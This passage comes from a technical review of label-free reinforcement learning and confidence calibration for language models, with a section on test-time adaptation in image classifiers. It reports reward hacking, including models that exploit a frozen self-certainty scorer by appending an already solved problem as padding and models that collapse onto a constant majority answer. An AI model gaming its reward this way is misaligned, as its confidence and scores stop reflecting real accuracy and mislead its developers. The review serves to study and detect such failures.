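Another of their baselines suggests that the model could already do much of the work of ranking correct answers above incorrect ones before training. They asked the untrained model whether its answer was true and used the probability of "true" as the confidence. On AIME 2024, this gave an AUROC of 0.865 for Qwen3-4B and 0.911 for Qwen3-8B, slightly better than TTCL's 0.856 and 0.882. Its calibration was much worse, with an ECE of 0.214 and 0.534, against TTCL's 0.065 and 0.120. The rise in AUROC from 0.652 therefore reflects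 how poor the model's stated confidence was before training, and doesn't show that TTCL found information the model lacked.

The measurements by Zollo and colleagues are consistent with this. In the untrained models they tested, agreement had an average AUROC 0.20 higher than stated confidence. TTCL raised Qwen3-4B's average AUROC over the four maths benchmarks by about the same amount, from 0.679 to 0.878. The models and questions differ, so the match may be partly luck.

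The model may also have memorised what confidence to state for each problem. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the model wrote 1,280 responses to each during 40 passes. When Zhang and colleagues ran RLCR on these problems with the true answers, Qwen3-4B's AUROC reached 0.996, so a model can evidently learn which of these problems it gets right. They tested the TTCL models' accuracy on other benchmarks but not their confidence, so a model that had memorised 30 old vote shares would get the same results as one that had learned to judge its own work.

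Zollo and colleagues did test new questions. They left the language model unchanged and trained a small separate predictor to estimate, from the model's internal activity, whether another sample would agree with its answer. With five samples per training question, the predictor had an ECE of 0.084 and an AUROC of 0.708. Training the same kind of predictor on true correctness raised the AUROC only to 0.732. Much of the ability of repeated votes to rank answers by likely correctness is therefore hard to recover from a single response, even with correctness labels. But because the language model is unchanged, it can still be sampled repeatedly for a vote on questions that justify the extra computation.

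Compared with keeping the old votes, TTCL does improve accuracy, and afterwards a single response provides both an answer and a usable confidence.

### The other signals in the trained model

A model whose stated confidence is well calibrated may still have other signals that are not. Zhang and colleagues don't report the vote share after TTCL, but it should rise as it does in TTRL, whether or not the majority is right, because answers are still rewarded for matching the majority. If it does, someone who sampled the trained model repeatedly and trusted the agreement would be misled, even though the stated confidence in each answer was reasonable.

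They do report average token probability for models trained with the ordinary internal rewards. These models had trained on about 14,000 DAPO problems. For Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Reward | MATH500: accuracy | Confidence | ECE | AIME 2024: accuracy | Confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.8% | 0.935 | 0.347 | 10.0% | 0.926 | 0.826 |
| Majority vote | 72.6% | 0.956 | 0.230 | 9.6% | 0.927 | 0.831 |
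| Self-certainty | 61.6% | 0.958 | 0.342 | 7.5% | 0.952 | 0.877 |
| Low entropy | 77.2% | 0.978 | 0.206 | 14.6% | 0.978 | 0.833 |

Across three models and these three rewards, ECE fell in eight of nine cases on MATH500 and rose in eight of nine on AIME 2024. Confidence rose on both sets, and accuracy usually rose by more than confidence on MATH500, the easier set, but not on AIME 2024. The figures don't include AUROC, so they don't show how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

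Training can make one confidence signal in a model better at predicting success while another gets worse. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state, at each step of a long task, the probability that the attempt would succeed. The reward used a Brier score to compare these probabilities with the real outcomes, and it also favoured repeating recorded actions. On simulated online shopping, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.462 to 0.850. After training, low token entropy had an AUROC of 0.430, so the model's next-token predictions were, if anything, more certain on attempts that failed. Before training, entropy had been a better predictor than stated confidence. Hathidara attributes entropy's failure as a predictor to a roughly sixfold fall in its average value.

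Part of that 0.850 comes from easy clues, since the step number and output length alone gave 0.799. The contrast with entropy is still large. The reward kept stated confidence tied to outcomes, and nothing did the same for entropy.

### The error inherited from the first votes

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the error from using votes in place of the truth. Let $p^*$ be the true probability that an answer is right. For any confidence $c$ between 0 and 1,

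$$\big|(c-s)^2-(c-p^*)^2\big|=|s-p^*|\,|2c-s-p^*|\le 2|s-p^*|.$$

On average over answers, the objective that TTCL optimises differs from the ideal one by at most $2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average gap between $s$ and $p^*$. This bound holds for any target between 0 and 1, even a useless one, so it is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is small, and measuring $\varepsilon$ requires the true answers.

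The bound is also loose. For a given question and answer, the answer is either right or wrong, so $p^*$ is 0 or 1. In the illustration with 100 questions, the original vote shares have a perfect level, yet $\varepsilon$ after sharpening is 0.276 and the bound is 0.55. Neither objective can exceed 1, so a bound of 0.55 rules out very little.

Zollo and colleagues give a more informative inequality. Among answers with the same stated confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy is at most the gap between confidence and vote share plus the gap between vote share and accuracy. Errors in opposite directions cancel within these gaps, and in the illustration the last two are both zero. TTCL training can shrink the gap between confidence and vote share, but the gap between vote share and accuracy depends on how well the recorded votes match the accuracy of the trained model's answers.

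The results fit this account. Depending on the model, TTCL's average ECE was 0.11 to 0.14 on maths and 0.21 to 0.27 on factual questions. Zollo and colleagues had also found that unmodified votes matched accuracy much better on maths than on factual questions.

The vote share can overstate or understate a model's accuracy. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and scatters its errors, sharpening makes it right every time, but training its confidence to match the old votes still teaches it to state about 0.6. This may be why Qwen3-8B stated an average confidence of 0.769 on MATH500 after TTCL while getting 89.0% right. On TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stated an average confidence of 0.169 while getting 50.2% right. Different wordings of the same answer may also have split its votes.

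The opposite error occurs when many samples share a mistake. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from sampling error, which more votes would remove. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence after TTCL was 0.387, but only 3.5% of its answers were right. A slower record can't correct a shared mistake that was already in the first votes.

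## Signals read from fixed copies and from the course of training

TTCL's record of earlier votes slows the feedback between a model and its own answers. Two groups instead took the reward from a frozen copy of the untrained model, so that training could not change the source of the reward. Training was stable when the reward came from the copy's stored votes, but when the copy scored solutions, the model in training learned to exploit the score within about 100 updates.

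### Stored labels and a frozen scorer

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) introduced Self-Rewarded Training, the method that collapsed on DAPO. It also tested a version that rewards the model for matching a stored answer to each problem instead of the current model's most common answer. The stored answer was the one Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave most often before training. This version was much more stable, and its accuracy was comparable to that of the original method.

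Zhao and colleagues used a fixed copy of the starting model to compute the self-certainty of each new solution. Near update 100, the model in training began to append an extra, already solved problem to its answers. Its answers suddenly became longer, and its accuracy on held-out problems collapsed. Training stayed stable when the current model did the scoring instead.

The two results differ because a stored label rewards a solution only for ending in one particular answer, whereas a scorer gives a value to any text. Self-certainty depends on every token, so a model can raise it with predictable padding even when the scorer is frozen.

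Stored labels also remove the reward for a constant answer. When the labels come from the model's current votes, a model that always answers 1 earns the full reward on every question. If 3% of the stored labels are 1, the same model earns an average reward of 0.03.

It is less clear why the current model was a safer scorer than the frozen one. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its scores changing along with the model, but predictable padding should raise the current model's average too. The current model is also not always a safe scorer, since accuracy fell to zero by update 80 in one of Lu and colleagues' later runs that used it.

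A scorer may be harder to exploit when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He and colleagues trained two small models on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and had each model judge its own expressions. Reward accuracy dropped around update 200, which they attribute to the model exploiting the check, but recovered and stayed above 0.5. True accuracy kept rising.

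The earlier test by He and colleagues fixed rewards using the initial votes, and accuracy on other problems fell to zero. This seems to contradict the benefit of stored labels, but the harm may have come from old solutions rather than old labels. He and colleagues describe the test as extremely "off-policy", meaning that the model kept learning from solutions written by a much earlier version of itself.

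### Estimating accuracy from stored labels

A stable reward can still be uninformative. If a model learns to match every stored label, its average reward is 1 whether the labels are right or wrong. But the labels do limit how far accuracy can move. Suppose a fraction $m$ of the labels are right and the model's answers match them a fraction $g$ of the time. When an answer matches its label, both are right or both are wrong, so

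$$|\,\text{single-answer accuracy}-m\,|\le 1-g.$$

If 78% of the labels are right and the model matches 95% of them, its accuracy is between 73% and 83%. This holds however the model was trained, even if it was rewarded for matching the labels. If the model matches every label, its accuracy equals $m$, the share of labels that are right.

Someone still has to estimate $m$, but only once for each set of questions, either by checking a sample of the labels or by trusting the original vote shares. Matching doesn't reveal which answers are wrong, though the stored vote shares may help. Because the labels are fixed, they can't improve, whereas in ordinary TTRL some majority answers change from wrong to right during training.

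If a model trained on current votes rarely matches the stored labels on questions outside its training set, the run would be worth inspecting, because a model that gives every question the same answer would match few labels. Frequent matches would be reassuring only if most of the labels were right. He and colleagues chose 32 problems because the majority answer was wrong, so a model that matched every stored label on those problems would get every one wrong.

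Shafayat and colleagues also measured the KL divergence per token between the trained model and the starting one. Both this divergence and the vote reward jumped when accuracy began to collapse, so someone without an answer key could watch for both jumps. However, divergence measures how much a model has changed, for better or worse, and it can stay small while a model becomes certain of a few answers, as in He and colleagues' run on 32 random problems. If training used a penalty strong enough to prevent any jump, the absence of one would no longer suggest that accuracy had held up.

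Marking a few answers during training is a more direct safeguard. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems, and used the true answers to decide when to stop training. Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every held-out benchmark, so the stopping point chosen with the small set was nearly optimal for all of them. Marking one answer to each of the 174 problems also estimates accuracy with a standard error of at most four percentage points.

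### Counting changed predictions

In image classification, Press and colleagues turned entropy minimisation into a way of measuring accuracy. Their method, Weighted Flips, has four steps:

1. Classify 1,000 of the new images with the original model, recording the predicted class and the confidence for each.
2. Adapt the model to the new images for 1,000 steps with RDumb, an entropy-based method that regularly resets the model to its original state.
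3. Classify the same 1,000 images again and find the ones whose predicted class has changed.
4. Add up the original confidence percentiles of those images and convert the total into an accuracy with a fitted curve.

For a total of $w$, the estimated accuracy in per cent is

$$75.66-0.32\,w+0.00036\,w^2.$$

One way to estimate the original model's accuracy is to add up the predictions that entropy minimisation changes, giving more weight to changes in confident predictions. Totals of 0, 100 and 200 give estimates of 75.7%, 47.3% and 26.1%. The reasoning is that when the original model is accurate, the images already form clear clusters, so entropy minimisation changes few predictions.

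Fitting the curve takes labels, which came from ordinary ImageNet images and some corrupted ones. Applying it to a new dataset takes none. Press and colleagues compared the method with four others on 23 datasets, using a ResNet-50. The errors, in percentage points, include:

| Estimator | Mean error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 26.0 | 99.9 |
| Share of images above a learned confidence threshold | 11.8 | 99.9 |
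| COT, which compares the model's outputs on new and familiar images | 8.2 | 30.4 |
| Weighted Flips | 5.75 | 21.6 |

COT was more accurate than Weighted Flips on all four collections of corrupted images, with an error of 2.2 points against 4.8 on ImageNet-C. Weighted Flips did better on many of the other types of image, such as ObjectNet's photographs of everyday objects, where its error was 2.7 points against COT's 10.4.

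The same curve worked for other networks, and its mean error was lower for five of the eight tested than for the ResNet-50. But the curve can't return an estimate above 75.7%, so it must underestimate the accuracy of any model that scores higher.

Weighted Flips estimates the accuracy of the original model and uses the adapted copy only to measure it. This keeps the estimate separate from the confidence that adaptation inflates, but it leaves the adapted model's own accuracy unknown.

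Training a model to avoid changed predictions would ruin the method. A model that never changed a prediction would have a total of zero and an estimated accuracy of 75.7%, even if it were always wrong. Using the estimate to decide when to stop adapting is also a problem, because stopping sooner usually leaves fewer changed predictions. A curve fitted after 1,000 steps would therefore overestimate accuracy after 100 steps.

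### Agreement between adapted models

Agreement between several adapted copies can provide an estimate for the adapted models themselves. Take a group of images that the copies can't tell apart, and suppose a fraction $q_k$ of the copies predict class $k$. If class $k$ is also the right answer for a fraction $q_k$ of the images, then

$$P(\text{two copies agree})=\sum_k q_k^2=P(\text{one copy is right}).$$

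With two classes and fractions of 0.7 and 0.3, the probability of agreement and the probability of a correct prediction are both 0.58. Under this condition, the rate of agreement equals accuracy, so accuracy can be estimated without labelling the images.

The condition is a form of calibration, which entropy minimisation can damage. If every copy collapses onto the same class, they agree on every image but are wrong on most of them. Without calibration, only disagreement gives a guarantee, which is an upper limit on average accuracy. When two copies disagree about an image, at least one is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least their rate of disagreement. If they disagree on 30% of images, their average accuracy can't exceed 85%.

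*AETTA* applies a version of this idea to a single adapted model by comparing its predictions with those it makes when random parts of the network are switched off. It also raises the estimated error when the predictions concentrate on a few classes, which is when agreement alone fails most badly. Across six adaptation methods, its estimates were on average 19.8 percentage points closer to the true accuracy than those of four baselines. That difference depends as much on the baselines' errors as on AETTA's own.

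Rewarding copies for agreeing would recreate the majority-vote reward, and agreement would stop being a signal of accuracy in the same way. The limit set by disagreement would still hold, but it would become less useful as disagreement disappeared. Growing disagreement is a good reason to stop training and check the model, but high agreement doesn't justify continuing.

### Confidence compared with the original model

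Tent trains a model to be more confident in every prediction, yet it often lowers confidence in the wrong ones. Lee, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, found this by running Tent on CIFAR-10-C for 50 rounds, each covering all 15 types of corruption, without ever resetting the model. For each image, they measured the change in the probability of the originally predicted class after adaptation.

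After 50 rounds, this change in probability separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.583 for the adapted model's confidence alone. An image whose original class rose in probability from 0.70 to 0.95 was therefore more likely to be correctly classified than one whose original class fell from 0.98 to 0.96, although the second has the higher confidence.

Lee and colleagues explain this by the way images affect one another through shared parameters. Among images with the same predicted class, the correctly classified ones push the parameters in similar directions, so their effects add up. A misclassified image pushes them in a different direction, and the combined effect of the correctly classified images can outweigh it. Wilson and colleagues give a similar explanation for why scattered wrong votes do little damage.

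Another, simpler explanation for the high AUROC may be that part of the signal is disagreement with a better model. In a comparable 50-round run, Tent's error rate on CIFAR-10-C was 45.8%, against 18.3% for the original model. When the adapted model switched to a different class, the original class was often correct, and its probability would have fallen sharply. This signal would still be useful for finding errors, but it might work less well when adaptation succeeds.

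Lee and colleagues then used the signal to choose the training images. At each step, they minimised entropy only on images whose original class had not lost probability. They also added a term that discouraged the model from predicting only a few classes. The error rates after 50 rounds were:

| Images | No adaptation | New $\mu$ and $\sigma$ only | Tent | Tent with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
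| CIFAR-10-C | 18.3% | 14.5% | 45.8% | 14.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 46.8% | 39.3% | 42.3% | 38.6% |
| TinyImageNet-C | 76.7% | 61.9% | 98.1% | 60.9% |

The changes prevented the severe damage, but the result was at most one point better than only recomputing $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The signal was evidently good enough to exclude many harmful updates over a long run. Error rates don't show whether it ranked predictions as well after this use as before.

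Using the change in probability directly as a reward would be much worse. The original probability $c$ is fixed, so training can increase the change only by raising the new probability. If training succeeded completely, the new probability would be 1 on every image, and the change would be $1-c$, which is largest where $c$ is lowest. If $c$ ranked correct predictions above incorrect ones, the change would rank them below.

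### How often the majority changes

For language models, Lin and colleagues track how often the majority answer to a problem changes. Their flip rate is the fraction of the last five votes whose majority answer differed from the previous one. If six successive majority answers are 15, 12, 15, 15, 12 and 12, it changed three times out of five, so the flip rate is 0.6.

In the reported TTRL runs, the flip rate typically peaked early and then fell before accuracy visibly dropped. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH500, correct answers made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it had fallen.

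Those two figures can't describe the whole benchmark, because the model's final accuracy was 52.1%. For the figures, Lin and colleagues point to their analysis of problems that the model ended up getting wrong. Choosing problems this way makes a fall in correct answers almost inevitable. The flip rate also falls on problems where the model settles on the right answer, but there correct answers become more common. A low flip rate therefore shows that the vote has settled, but not whether the answer is correct.

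To tell the two cases apart, Lin and colleagues record whether a problem's flip rate has ever exceeded 0.3, which takes at least two changes in five votes. They treat a problem as high-risk if its majority answer once changed this often but now has a high vote share. This test isn't conclusive either, because the majority may have settled on the correct answer.

Their method uses the flip rate to reduce the weight of some rewards, give a small reward to common minority answers, and skip 70% of updates on high-risk problems, up to a limit. For Llama on MATH500, accuracy rose from 52.1% with ordinary TTRL to 57.3%, and the share of degraded problems fell from 53.8% to 24.0%. (The 53.8% figure was hard to reconcile with the ordinary run's overall accuracy.) For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy rose only from 81.0% to 82.0%.

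The paper describes its first change inconsistently. According to the abstract, the method reduces the weight of at-risk updates as the flip rate declines, but the main factor in the formula, $1-0.5\times\text{flip rate}$, is smallest when the flip rate is high. By the paper's own figures, correct answers are also most common then.

Acting on the flip rate also changed what it indicated. In ordinary runs, a falling flip rate was the warning sign. In the modified runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the flip rate peaked lower and fell sooner, yet final accuracy was similar or slightly higher (53.8% against 52.4% on AMC). A threshold chosen from ordinary runs could therefore raise a false alarm in a modified one. Lin and colleagues regard the order of events as causal evidence that controlling the flips improved accuracy, but their method both changed the rewards and skipped updates, so timing alone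 can't show which change mattered.

A reward for a low flip rate would favour any settled answer, right or wrong, and a reward for a high one would favour switching between answers. A stopping rule based on the flip rate is more plausible. Pausing training while the majority is still changing would preserve some correct minority answers, but it would also prevent improvement on problems where the right answer was about to become the majority. Lin and colleagues say their method is most useful when initial accuracy is roughly 30–70% and may need new settings for each dataset.

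### Time to collapse

He and colleagues use the timing of a model's collapse to predict how much it would gain from training on true answers. They train the model on majority votes and record the "model collapse step", the first step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Among seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that took longer to collapse generally gained more on AIME 2024 from one pass through DAPO with true answers.

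The collapse step predicted this gain better than the difference between a model's chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts and its single-answer accuracy. He and colleagues sped up the collapse by making a separate update for each question in a batch. The seven models then collapsed after 22, 14, 19, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. They estimate that these runs used 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven on true answers.

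Three models collapsed by step 22 and the other four lasted past step 100, so the correlation could come largely from the difference between these two groups. Choosing between two fairly similar models is a harder test.

The training needs no labels, but recording the collapse step does, because the formula that He and colleagues give for reward accuracy uses the true answer to every question. Their claim that the method needs no true answers therefore contradicts their own definition.

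A small labelled set might be enough in practice, since a fall from 50% to below 1% is easy to detect. Replacing reward accuracy with a signal that needs no labels is harder. Vote share would not work, because it can approach one whether the answers are right or wrong. Counting how many different questions receive the same final answer would detect a model that always answers 1, but not a model that gives a different wrong answer to each question. Researchers would need to compare each substitute separately with the gains from training on true answers.

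The collapse step would also stop being a useful signal if developers tried to maximise it. They could delay collapse by changing the training settings, such as sampling fewer solutions per question, without making the model any better at learning from true answers. Comparing models by their collapse step is therefore fair only when they are all trained with the same settings.

The 1% threshold comes far too late to be a useful stopping rule. Every correct solution that matches the majority counts towards reward accuracy, so by then fewer than 1% of the model's solutions are both correct and in the majority.
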